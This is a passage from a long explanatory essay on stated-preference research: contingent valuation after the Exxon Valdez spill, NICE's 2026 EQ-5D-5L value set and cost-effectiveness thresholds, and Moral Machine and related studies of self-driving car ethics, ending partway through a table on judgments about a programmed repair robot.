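The option to buy something never has negative value, so anyone who might want it should say yes. Appeals for donations are worse, because a respondent can encourage the appeal by saying yes and then leave the giving to others. Carson, who worked out these conditions with Theodore Groves, adds that the answer must not affect later offers. The Alaska interviews broke this rule by asking about a second price. Someone who had just heard that the plan cost $30 might refuse $60 because they suspected the government would waste the difference. Carson and colleagues expected such suspicions to lower their estimate.

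All of this assumes that respondents know v, the amount a plan is worth to them. A good incentive can stop them from misreporting v, but they still have to work it out themselves.

### From votes to a figure

A yes at $30 shows only that the plan is worth at least $30 to that person, so researchers need a formula to turn the votes into an average value. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* with a textbook exercise about buying poor farmland and letting it return to wetland for migrating birds. Across ten prices, the share of people willing to pay falls from 91% at $5 to 2% at $50. They assume 100 respondents at each price and try six formulas.

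The most cautious formula counts people at the highest price they would accept:

mean = sum over all prices of price × (share saying yes at that price − share saying yes at the next price up)

The 9% who refuse $5 count as zero, those who would pay $5 but not the next price count as $5, and the 2% who accept $50 count as $50, even if they would pay far more. The result is $18.

Another method fits an S-shaped curve to the answers:

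share saying yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.80 − 0.14 × price))

Half of people say yes when 0.14 × price equals 2.80, so the estimate is $20. A third method fits a straight line, 0.95 − 0.021 × price, which reaches zero at about $45. The average willingness to pay is the area of the triangle under the line, ½ × 0.95 × 45, or about $21. The other three formulas also give between $18 and $21, so the choice of formula makes little difference when the answers are this tidy.

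Whitehead and colleagues then applied the same formulas to 120 real data sets from 51 published studies, and the choice of formula mattered a great deal. In 22% of comparisons between neighbouring prices, the share saying yes did not fall as it should when the price rose. Much of this is probably chance, because the studies averaged 71 respondents per price, which leaves a random error of about six percentage points in each share. A larger problem is that about 23% of people, on average, still said yes at the highest price. Nobody knows whether they would have stopped at a dollar more or at ten times the price, and each formula gives a different estimate.

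The S-shaped curve also produced negative values in about 18% of the data sets. This happens when the curve suggests that fewer than half of people would accept the plan even for free. It then crosses the halfway mark at a price below zero, as if the typical person would have to be paid to accept a wetland. Some people may dislike wetlands, but many of those who refuse a low price are probably indifferent or object to the tax. A common correction cuts off the negative part of the curve, and the corrected estimates were on average about four times as high as the uncorrected ones.

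The choice of formula can affect whether a survey seems to work. In 52 tests using the data, theory predicted that one group would be willing to pay more than another, for instance because its plan removes a larger health risk. The difference was statistically significant in 60% of these tests with the cautious formula, but in only 37% with the corrected curve. Larger samples reduced the problems, and asking each person about several plans may also help.

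The Alaska data were better than most, with about 260 respondents at each price and support that fell with every price increase. Even so, an estimated 9% of respondents would have paid more than $250. Counted at $250 each, they account for $22 of the cautious $53.60 estimate of the mean, and so for two-fifths of the damages based on it.

### What people say and what they pay

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or do and what they actually pay or do. In a typical experiment, researchers ask one group whether they would buy something at a given price and offer another group the chance to buy it at that price with real money.

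Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies of what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, and the mean was 2.60. The mean is higher because ratios can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, and a few were very large, with the highest at 25. If five studies find ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 8, the median is 1.35 and the mean is 2.63, although four of the five are below 2. The common claim that people overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of two or three matches the mean but is too high for the typical comparison.

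The bias grew with the amount people said they would pay. In one model, people who say $10 would pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 would pay about half that. This suggests that the $4.87 billion estimate for Prince William Sound may be too high, because it depends heavily on large answers. However, most of the comparisons in this literature did not involve a compulsory tax.

A later and larger review, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019), found much the same. Across 462 comparisons from 87 studies, the median ratio was 1.41 and the mean was 2.11. In about a third of the comparisons, researchers had tried to reduce the bias, and there the median was 1.08 and the mean was 1.42. In the rest, the median was 1.58 and the mean was 2.52.

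Three corrections have good support. Researchers can warn people before the question that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, a technique called cheap talk. They can ask those who say yes how sure they are, and count only the confident ones. They can also persuade people that the results will influence a real decision, as the theory of the honest vote requires. Penn and Hu (2018) analyzed 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* and found that all three corrections reduced the bias. They also found that auctions did little better than a referendum question, contrary to what many researchers believe.

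This does not establish that corrected surveys are accurate to within 8%, because the studies with corrections may have differed in other ways from those without, and a median near 1 can hide large errors in both directions. Atozou and colleagues also found that the corrections worked better for private goods, such as food, than for public ones. Another weakness of the confidence question is that the estimate depends on the cutoff. Researchers can keep lowering the estimate by counting only people who are 80%, 90% or 100% sure, and they can tell which cutoff is right only by comparing the results with real payments, which don't exist for passive use value.

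Carson thinks this literature is nearly irrelevant to a good survey. In many of the experiments, researchers told people repeatedly that their answers would have no effect. In others, they compared promised donations with actual ones, a setting where respondents have an interest in falsely saying yes. In one such study, which the NOAA panel discussed, researchers asked for money to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. More people offered to give when the question was hypothetical, but those who gave real money gave about as much as the others had promised. The theory predicts extra yeses here, and asking about a tax that people could not avoid might well have removed them.

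For a fairer test, Carson points to 616 comparisons between contingent valuation and estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to go fishing. The survey figures averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones. Surveys worded like real ballot measures have also predicted the votes well, if "don't know" answers are counted as no. This is good evidence that surveys are reliable for things people use or vote on, but weaker evidence for something like a remote coastline, which respondents have no experience of. The behavioural estimates also contain errors.

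### Whether the amount matters

If people would pay something to save 2,000 birds, they should usually pay more to save 200,000. In a well-known test, researchers asked shoppers what they would pay for a measure to stop migrating birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. They told some shoppers that it would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answer was about the same in all three groups. Critics of such surveys concluded that the answers reflected the "warm glow" of helping much more than the value people placed on the birds.

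The study had a flaw, because researchers also told the three groups that the birds were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cares about the survival of the species could reasonably consider all three losses minor. When Michael Hanemann repeated the test in a shopping mall with 1% and 10% of the population, people offered significantly more for the larger group. But this only partly justifies the original answers. Someone who cares about the suffering of each bird has a hundred times as much reason to save 200,000 as to save 2,000, and the original respondents ignored that difference when they were also given a percentage.

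The best test, which followed the NOAA panel's guidelines, concerned old deposits of the pesticide DDT and other chemicals off the coast of southern California. One sample of 1,857 people heard that the chemicals were harming the reproduction of two bird and two fish species, and that a clean-up would solve the problem in 5 years instead of 50. Another 953 heard only about the fish, which would recover in 5 years instead of 15 with a clean-up. At a tax of $10, 56% voted for the larger programme and 36% for the smaller one. Cautious estimates of the average amount people would pay were $63.24 for the larger programme and $34.02 for the smaller one.

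So people responded to the amount, but it is hard to say whether they responded enough. The larger programme spared four species 45 years of trouble and the smaller one spared two species ten years, a ratio of nine to one if every species and year counts equally. People offered less than twice as much for the larger programme. They may have cared mainly about the eagles and falcons, or given little weight to the distant future, and no theory gives a correct ratio between the two offers. Carson cites 30 other comparisons in which people offered more for the larger good. These refute the claim that survey answers never depend on the amount, but they do not show that anyone can safely scale a survey result to value a larger or smaller project.

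A stricter test checks whether the parts add up to the whole:

value of A and B together = value of A + value of B to someone who already has A and has paid for it

In *Contingent Valuation* (1994), Diamond and Hausman wrote that they knew of no survey that had passed the adding-up test, which checks whether the value people put on two things together equals the value of the first plus the value of the second once they have the first. Carson replied that it is hard to imagine having bought one thing while pricing another, and that students fail the same test with coffee and pizza. His reply is a good defence of the respondents but less useful to a government. An official deciding between two projects and a combined one needs values that add up, whereas a café can charge for coffee and pizza without knowing whether a customer's values do.

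### Paying to keep something, or being paid to lose it

The Alaska team asked what people would pay to prevent another spill, although the lawsuit was about one that had already happened. If the public had a right to a clean Sound, its loss was the least money it would have accepted as compensation for the damage, a measure called willingness to accept. The panel agreed that this was the right measure in principle, but recommended asking what people would pay because it expected them to demand unrealistic compensation. Respondents also find questions about compensation odd, since they don't believe that they personally own a coastline and could sell it.

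The most a person would pay to keep something and the least she would accept to give it up can be far apart, even if her preferences are perfectly consistent. A pensioner with $500 to spare can pay at most $500 to keep the view from her window, but she might refuse $20,000 to lose it. The gap is usually small for goods she can replace, such as a tin of beans, because she loses almost nothing if she is given the price of another. Hanemann showed that the gap can be very large when money cannot buy a close substitute, which is often true of public goods. Psychologists add that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

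People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and Hausman treats this gap as evidence against the surveys. Carson replies that the gap is about as large when people trade with real money, and he seems to be right about that. But the gap gives whoever writes the question a good deal of influence over the result. If the NHS asked parents what they would pay to keep their baby's DNA out of a research database, it would be assuming that it had the right to use the data. Asking what payment they would want for letting the data in would assume that the right was the family's. The second figure could be many times the first, and a survey can't show which assumption is correct.

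### Hopeless or practical

Hausman and Carson set out their positions in the same issue of an economics journal in 2012. Hausman had edited the volume of research from Exxon's conference, and Carson had led the economic side of the government's damage assessment in the Exxon case.

Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called the method hopeless. He argued that after two decades of research, people still overstated what they would pay, wanted far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and gave similar answers about very different amounts of a good. He attributed the last problem to respondents "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Until researchers solved these problems, he would give the surveys no weight in public decisions. He suggested that experts could instead estimate the cost of restoring the environment, and elected politicians could decide the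 rest.

Carson replied that a survey's reliability depends on how well it is done, and that most of the supposed anomalies also appear when people spend real money. He argued that without a survey, the analysis would give passive use a value of zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Other economists also answered Hausman's objections in detail, although Whitehead (2013) presented their reply as evidence that the debate was still open and did not claim to have won it.

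The near-identical results of 1991 and 1993 don't refute the charge that people invent their answers. Both samples heard the same long explanation and saw the same pictures, and people who make up an answer from the same material may well make up similar ones. The California test is somewhat better evidence for Carson, because neither sample knew about the other version and the people who heard about less damage offered less. But they too may have formed their preferences during the interview. Such preferences may still have value, since jurors also form their views from what they hear in court, but the researchers' choice of material then matters much more than it would if they were only recording existing opinions.

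Hausman's alternative has a similar weakness. Restoring a coast may cost much more or much less than the coast is worth to people, and dead birds cannot be restored. Experts can propose new habitat somewhere else, but someone still has to decide how much of it would make up for the loss. Carson's extreme example is a rule that lets a developer destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay in exchange for restored prairie in Nebraska. But parliaments protect many things without putting a price on them, so Carson is wrong to suggest that the only alternative is a value of zero.

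How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the plan's cost. If the escort ships had cost each household $5, the plan would have been worth it on every estimate from the Alaska survey, even after dividing by 2.6 to allow for hypothetical bias. At $50, the plan would have lost a vote based on the median of $30, but narrowly passed a cost–benefit test based on the cautious mean of $53.60. Setting damages is harder than making either decision, because a court has to name an exact sum.

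## Health surveys that help decide which treatments are funded

Health researchers in Britain ask people how many years of life they would give up to avoid being ill, whereas surveys about oil spills ask people to put a price on something they have never bought. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the NHS in England should pay for new medicines, uses the answers about illness to work out how much good a medicine does for its price. NICE recommends about 70 medicines a year, 91% of those it evaluates.

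The answers are stated preferences about an imaginary trade. Nobody can actually trade away years of life, so researchers cannot check the answers for hypothetical bias by comparing them with real trades.

### Measuring health in years

To compare a migraine drug with a cancer drug, NICE needs a unit that covers both comfort and survival. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts for the same:

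QALYs = years lived × value of the person's health in those years

Full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0, so two years at 0.5 make one QALY.

Patients describe their health on a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities (such as work and housework), pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original 1990 version offers three answers to each question, and the 2009 version offers five, from "no problems" to "extreme problems". *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom* (2026), from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, explains that the answers form a five-digit code. In the 2009 version, full health is 11111 and the worst state is 55555. This version can describe 3,125 states, compared with 243 for the original.

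A value set converts each code into a number. In its simplest form it starts from 1 and makes a deduction for each problem:

value = 1 − the deductions for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety

Patients fill in the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, but the general public's preferences determine how much each health problem lowers the score. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) requires these preferences to come from a representative sample of the UK population, using a method that makes people choose between options.

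### Trading years for health

The usual method is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks a woman to imagine living in a certain state for ten years and then dying. Would she prefer that, or a shorter life in full health? The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until she finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, then

10 × v = 7, so v = 0.7

This assumes that she cares only about her health and counts every year equally. A mother who wants to see her children grow up might refuse to give up any time, however much she would hate the illness. Her answer would give the illness a value of 1, the same as full health.

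Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state, so no healthy life is short enough to match it. For these states, the interviewer adds ten healthy years at the start. The choice is then between ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state, and x healthy years followed by death. At the point of indifference,

10 + 10v = x, so v = (x − 10) / 10

Someone who settles on six years gives the state a value of −0.4. The lowest possible value is −1, from a person who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. Anyone who thinks the state is worse than that cannot express it.

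Negative answers have a large effect on averages. If three people value a health state at 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8, the average is 0.2. This implies that life in that state is barely worth living, a view none of the three holds.

### From an interview to a funding decision

Suppose a skin disease causes moderate pain and moderate anxiety (11133). Three members of the public say that ten years in this state are as good as six, seven and eight healthy years, so its average value is 0.7. A new drug reduces both problems to slight ones (11122), a state the same people value at 0.85 on average. Patients take the drug for ten years. It doesn't lengthen their lives, and it costs the NHS £42,000 more per patient than the current treatment. Then

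extra QALYs = 10 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 1.5

cost per extra QALY = £42,000 / 1.5 = £28,000

A real appraisal would use a full value set, model how the disease develops, and give less weight to costs and benefits in later years.

The committee compares the result with a threshold. In April 2026 the standard threshold rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000 (NICE 2026, *Changes to NICE's cost-effectiveness thresholds take effect*). *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds* (Bean, Monteil and Hewitt) reports that committees may choose the figure they will accept within that range. The committee could well recommend the skin drug at £28,000 per QALY, but at £50,000 it would normally refuse unless the company cut the price. Exceptions are made for the most severe conditions, where committees multiply the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7, and for very rare diseases, where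 NICE uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000.

The government decided to raise the threshold and changed the regulations to let ministers set it, according to a minister's answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). The public's survey answers therefore determine how many QALYs a drug provides, but not how much the NHS will pay for each one.

The method is less well founded for children, including any whose diseases newborn sequencing might find. The standard EQ-5D and its values are for adults, and NICE recommends no particular measure for children. Analysts have often applied the adult values to a children's version of the questionnaire. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, calls this inappropriate and describes work on a separate set of values for children.

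### Two attempts at a new value set

Until 2026 NICE relied on interviews from 1993 that used the three-level questionnaire. In 2018 Nancy Devlin and colleagues published values for the five-level version, based on interviews with about 1,000 people in England. NICE decided not to use them because an independent quality check and four outside experts had raised concerns about the quality and reliability of the interview data and about the statistical methods. The 2018 study was one of the first of its kind, and researchers later improved the standard interview and added more quality control.

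Devlin's team rejected the criticisms and published a defence. *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L*, by NICE and the Department of Health and Social Care, weighed the expense of a new study against the risk of misallocating public money by using values that misrepresented the public. NICE eventually asked for a new study with stricter checks. In the meantime, it had analysts convert answers from the five-level questionnaire to the 1993 values.

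For the new study, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Donna Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults from all four UK nations, 1,102 of them by video call, between January and September 2023. Each person valued ten of 102 health states, so a typical state received almost 120 answers before the researchers removed those that participants said they would reconsider. A statistical model then estimated values for all 3,125 states, over 3,000 of which nobody had valued directly. An independent team checked the data at five points during the study.

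Usual activities and anxiety or depression now count for more than in the old value set. Mobility and self-care count for relatively less, according to OHE, and pain is still the biggest concern. The worst state has almost the same value as before, −0.567 compared with −0.594, but values between the extremes are generally higher and closer together. The average across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322, although many of those states are rare among real patients.

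### Longer lives and better ones

Higher values for health states make each extra year of life worth more, but when the values are also closer together, an improvement in health is worth less. For example, a treatment might raise a patient's health from 0.5 to 0.7 on the old values and from 0.65 to 0.78 on the new ones. The improvement is then worth 0.13 QALYs a year instead of 0.20, while an extra year of life after treatment is worth 0.78 QALYs instead of 0.70.

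*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) tests how much this matters in practice by recalculating 39 past decisions from 37 NICE appraisals. It uses the original economic models and changes only the health values. It converts the old values to new ones using data from 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
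|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% on average | −11.1% on average |
| Other conditions, longer life | 11 | rose in 7, fell in 4 | fell in 7, rose in 4 |
| Other conditions, better quality of life only | 11 | −37.5% on average | +61.4% on average |

All 17 cancer treatments gained, and all 11 treatments that only improve quality of life lost. The second group included treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, eczema and psoriasis. Eleven decisions are too few for a precise average, and the researchers did not choose the sample to represent all of NICE's work. But the direction of the change follows from the arithmetic and would probably be the same for most similar treatments.

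If the skin drug's benefit fell by 37.5%, it would provide about 0.94 QALYs instead of 1.5, and the cost per QALY would rise from £28,000 to £44,800. To bring that down to £35,000, the company would have to reduce the extra cost by 22%.

NICE expects few patients to lose access. It says most treatments in this group provide very small gains, so a small price cut can greatly lower the cost per QALY. This is true if the existing treatment costs nearly as much as the new one. If a £10,000 drug replaces a £9,000 drug, a cut of £375 lowers the extra cost by 37.5%, enough to cancel out the average loss. But if the new drug replaces a cheap cream, the company would have to cut the drug's price by more than a third. NICE bases its forecast on confidential commercial data, which outsiders cannot check. It acknowledges that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative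 colitis are among those who could lose out, and plans to brief committees about them.

NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article from the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. The association had done its own assessment of 71 appraisals and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. Its members sell those medicines, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its assessment agrees with NICE's on which types of treatment gain and which lose. NICE had consulted on a plan to apply the new values only to evaluations that began after the change, and not to reopen old decisions just to recalculate them.

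### New preferences or new methods

Cooper, a NICE adviser, says in *Better data for better decisions* that the new values reflect what people today consider important about their health. That may well be true, but the differences from the old values do not necessarily show a change in what people want, because researchers also changed the questionnaire, the interview and the statistical model between 1993 and 2023.

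How researchers run the interviews and analyse the answers seems to affect the values a great deal. The worst possible state was valued at −0.594 in the old value set, −0.285 in Devlin's and −0.567 in the new one. Changes in preferences alone are a less likely explanation for these differences, because people would have had to become far more tolerant of extreme illness and then change their minds again.

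The old model also deducted a single extra 0.269 if a patient had one or more extreme problems. Someone with extreme pain and no other problems scored 0.264, and someone with "some" pain scored 0.796. The extra deduction accounts for half of that difference, so it greatly increased the measured benefit of a drug that reduced extreme pain to some pain. The analysts also had to choose how to value states worse than death. Answers in the 1993 interviews could imply values as low as −39 for these states, and the analysts rescaled them to lie between −1 and 0. A different rescaling would have produced different values from the same answers.

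Even the lower weight on mobility is hard to interpret, because the worst mobility level changed from "confined to bed" in the old questionnaire to "unable to walk about" in the new one. Most people would probably consider being confined to bed worse, so the weight could have fallen without any change in how much people value getting around. The greater weight on anxiety and depression is more likely to reflect a real change in values, since people now discuss mental health much more openly than in 1993, but the five-level questionnaire may also have contributed to the increase.

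Repeating the 1993 interviews word for word with a new sample would help to separate the effect of new methods from a change in public values. NICE cites studies from other countries that found large differences between older and newer value sets, but these are also hard to interpret where the methods changed. NICE can still reasonably prefer the new values because the data are recent and the checks were stricter, but it has much less evidence that the British public now cares more about living longer and less about living well.

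The interviewers asked people about their own health, not about whether the NHS should favour drugs that extend life. According to OHE, when researchers ask how the health service should set priorities for people at the end of life, many respondents would put better quality of life ahead of longer survival. The new values instead give more weight to longer survival. People can consistently hold both views, just as parents can want one thing for their own baby and another for the screening programme, but a value set records only what people want for themselves.

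### Whether patients should do the valuing

Members of the public mostly have to guess what an illness is like, and there is good evidence that they guess badly. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) used handheld computers to ask 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people about their moods several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were about equally good, although the healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. They had not foreseen that patients adapt. Paul Dolan, who produced the 1990s value set, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later argued that people who imagine an illness think too much about the shock of becoming ill and too little about living with it.

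Reviews disagree on whether patients give higher values than the public. A 2006 review found no significant difference overall, while a 2010 review found that patients' values were higher, depending on the method. Where a gap exists, the public's ignorance of what a condition is like is only part of the explanation. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) studied people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, and people whose colostomies had been reversed. Both groups knew what a colostomy was like, but the former patients would have given up more of their lives to avoid having one than the current patients would. The former patients may have forgotten how well they had coped, or the current patients may have been making the best of something they could not change.

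The main argument for asking the public is that they pay for the health service and do not yet know which illnesses they will have. Patients might exaggerate how bad their own condition is to attract funding. But patients who have adapted to their condition could weaken the case for funding a cure by answering honestly. Suppose the public values life in a wheelchair at 0.6 and wheelchair users value it at 0.8. A cure is then worth 0.4 QALYs a year using the public's value, but only 0.2 using the users' value. Keeping a wheelchair user alive for another year would be worth 0.8 QALYs instead of 0.6. Using patients' values would therefore tend to move money from improving quality of life to extending life, the same direction as NICE's change in 2026.

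One could accept this result and argue that if wheelchair users live nearly as well as anyone else, the NHS should spend the money on people who are worse off. That argument is reasonable if wheelchair users have learned new skills and found new things to enjoy, but less convincing if they have stopped hoping for more, as people living in deprivation sometimes do. Patients' good moods are not enough to decide the question either, because someone who is cheerful on dialysis may still want a working kidney very much.

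Researchers could instead keep asking the public but help people make better guesses. Peter Ubel and colleagues (2005) asked people to think about how their feelings had changed after upsetting events in their own lives. The participants then rated life with paraplegia more highly than they had before. Surveys that include such an exercise will get higher values than surveys that leave it out, because people who haven't done the exercise have probably underestimated their ability to adapt.

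## Choice experiments about self-driving cars and human enhancement

In conjoint analysis, people make many choices between options that differ in several features at once, and researchers use those choices to estimate how much weight people give each feature. A car maker, for example, might show people pairs of cars that differ in price, range and colour, and work out how much each feature matters to them. People don't have to say how important colour is, so the method can detect tacit values that a questionnaire would miss. Researchers have used it, or similar methods, to study technologies that few people have tried.

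### The Moral Machine

The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers from the MIT Media Lab and several universities launched in June 2016. It shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and different characters die in each case. Users click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

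The accidents vary on nine dimensions. Six concern the characters: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, athletes or large people, and high or low social status. The other three are whether the car stays on course or swerves, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In each session of 13 accidents, a program generates two to test each of the six character dimensions and one completely at random. It also varies the other three dimensions at random. Young characters are therefore no more likely than old ones to be in the car's path, so if users spare the young more often, the car's course can't explain it.

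The effect of a feature is the difference between two shares:

effect = share of groups with the feature that users spare − share of groups with the alternative that users spare

Suppose 200 people each judge one accident in which a self-driving car can spare either a child or an elderly person. For 100 of them, the car has to swerve to spare the child, and 70 choose that. For the other 100, the car spares the child by staying on course, and 80 choose that. In total, 150 people (75%) spare the child and 50 (25%) spare the elderly person, so the effect of being young is the difference, 0.50. The same answers also give the effect of staying on course. In the first group 30 people choose this, and in the second group 80 do, for a total of 110 (55%). The other 45% choose to swerve, so the effect is 0.10.

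An average like this can hide disagreement. The age effect would be 0.50 whether everyone spared the child three times out of four, or three quarters of people always spared the child and the rest always spared the elderly person. In the second case, a government would face much more opposition to a rule favouring children.

### What users chose

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the choice was between younger and older people, users spared the younger group about three quarters of the time, an effect of 0.49. The preference for staying on course was one of the weakest, at 0.06, and the preference for pedestrians over passengers was also weak. Users more clearly preferred to spare people crossing legally over those crossing illegally, executives over homeless people, athletes over large people, and women over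 men.

The size of these effects depends partly on which groups the website paired. The main analysis included accidents that set young characters against older ones and men against women, but none with similar groups on both sides. Awad and colleagues expected that including such accidents would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. In the invented example, if half the accidents had set a child against a child, or an elderly person against an elderly person, half of each group would have survived those accidents whatever people chose. The overall share of children spared would fall from 75% to 62.5%, the share of elderly people spared would rise from 25% to 37.5%, and the effect would drop from 0.50 to 0.25 without anyone changing their mind.

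In the accidents designed to compare ages, both sides also had the same number of characters. The figure of 0.49 is therefore little help in predicting whether users would save one child or two pensioners. That choice is closer to the trade-offs a rule would have to cover.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 users each, and a program sorted them into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern cluster. Southern users also favoured women and athletes more than users in the other clusters did, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. In countries with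 more economic inequality, users treated executives and homeless people more unequally.

Users came to the site because they had heard about it, not through random selection, so the tiny random error in the age effect (0.0008) is almost irrelevant. Awad and colleagues find the national patterns reassuring, since users in countries culturally closer to the United States on the World Values Survey also gave answers more similar to those of American users, with a correlation of 0.49. This is reasonable evidence that the differences between countries are real, but weaker evidence about the strength of preferences in any one country. If the site attracted young technology enthusiasts everywhere, the answers in every country could be off by a similar amount and the pattern would remain.

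Among the 492,921 users who described themselves in an optional survey, age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to preferences, and none of them reversed a preference. An unusual mix of ages or incomes therefore probably did not distort the results much. The results could still be biased by whatever makes some people want to judge hypothetical crashes, which the survey did not measure.

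### Letting people refuse to choose

In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed that cars should not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. Users of the Moral Machine could not say they agreed, because they had to pick one group or the other.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly divided about 2,350 Americans and Britons into two groups. One group had to say whom self-driving cars should be programmed to kill and whom to save, and its answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other group could also answer that cars should treat both lives equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment when the choice was between children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the most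 popular answer for all eight features tested except the number of lives.

Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted cars to discriminate by race.

In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. Someone could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than before.

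The second study used a different sample, made up only of Americans, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Most respondents still usually favored equal treatment. With the new wording, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. Even a fall of 27 points from 80% would leave a small majority for ignoring age. The exception was legality, where 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

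Awad and colleagues also argued that anyone who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, for example by always keeping the car on course. If millions of users had done so, the age effect would have been close to zero. That is true, but it is a lot to expect of users. Someone who believes in equal treatment but has to pick a victim may well save the child every time to break the tie. Their choices would look the same as those of someone who wants a law that puts children first.

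### The gap over social status

The reply also contained unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After judging 13 accidents, users could choose to help explain their decisions on a page with nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users who thought age should not matter could leave it in the middle or move it there. The analysis covers the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

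For most features, the explicit answers matched the choices. Users again strongly supported sparing humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The choices had revealed only weak preferences on gender, fitness, passengers and staying on course, and the most common slider position for these was equality. On social status, however, users had tended to save executives over homeless people in the choices but mostly asked for equal treatment on the slider.

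Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may show an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. If so, the experiment measured a gap between a tacit value favouring high-status people and an articulated value favouring equality.

The sliders' starting positions support this reading. The website set each slider roughly where the user's own choices suggested it belonged, rather than in the middle. People often leave a setting near where they find it, so this probably made the explicit answers look more like the choices. The gap over status appeared anyway, but the agreement on the other eight features is less impressive than it seems. The results were similar when the team counted only people who had moved the relevant slider, though even they may not have moved it far enough.

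Status may not be the only gap between the choices and the sliders. The choices somewhat favoured women and athletes, but the most common slider position for gender and fitness was equality. Awad and colleagues count this as agreement because both preferences were weak, but these could equally be two smaller gaps of the same kind.

The status gap between users' choices and their slider settings is harder to interpret. The slider made its subject obvious, so users who think executives matter more may have been too embarrassed to say so. In that case, their choices revealed a value that they hid on the slider, and they do not sincerely endorse equality. Alternatively, users may have saved the executive because they guessed that more people depended on an executive's income. Their choices would then not be about status as such, and might not conflict with their slider settings. Moving a slider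 for a few seconds also involves little reflection, so calling the result an "articulated value" overstates it.

A better test would show users their choices, tell them that a car would follow the same pattern, and ask whether they would change the choices or the principle. Bigman and Gray did something similar with 993 Americans, who chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions would depend only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, while the other's would also depend on age, gender and status. Most respondents (89.9%) chose the first car. But a respondent who wanted to save children first might have rejected the second car because it also favoured the rich, so the result does not show whether people object to each feature individually. The slider data are good evidence that people's choices can depart from the principles they state, but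 not that the principles are what they really value.

### When people remember the programmers

Participants in the Moral Machine judge what a self-driving car should do, although engineers would have to decide that in advance. Chen and Xie tested whether mentioning the people who make such decisions changes moral judgments in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026). They gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Switching the train to a side track would save the four but kill another miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether switching was permissible and whether it should happen.

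| Whom participants judged | Switching is permissible | Switching should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that company engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

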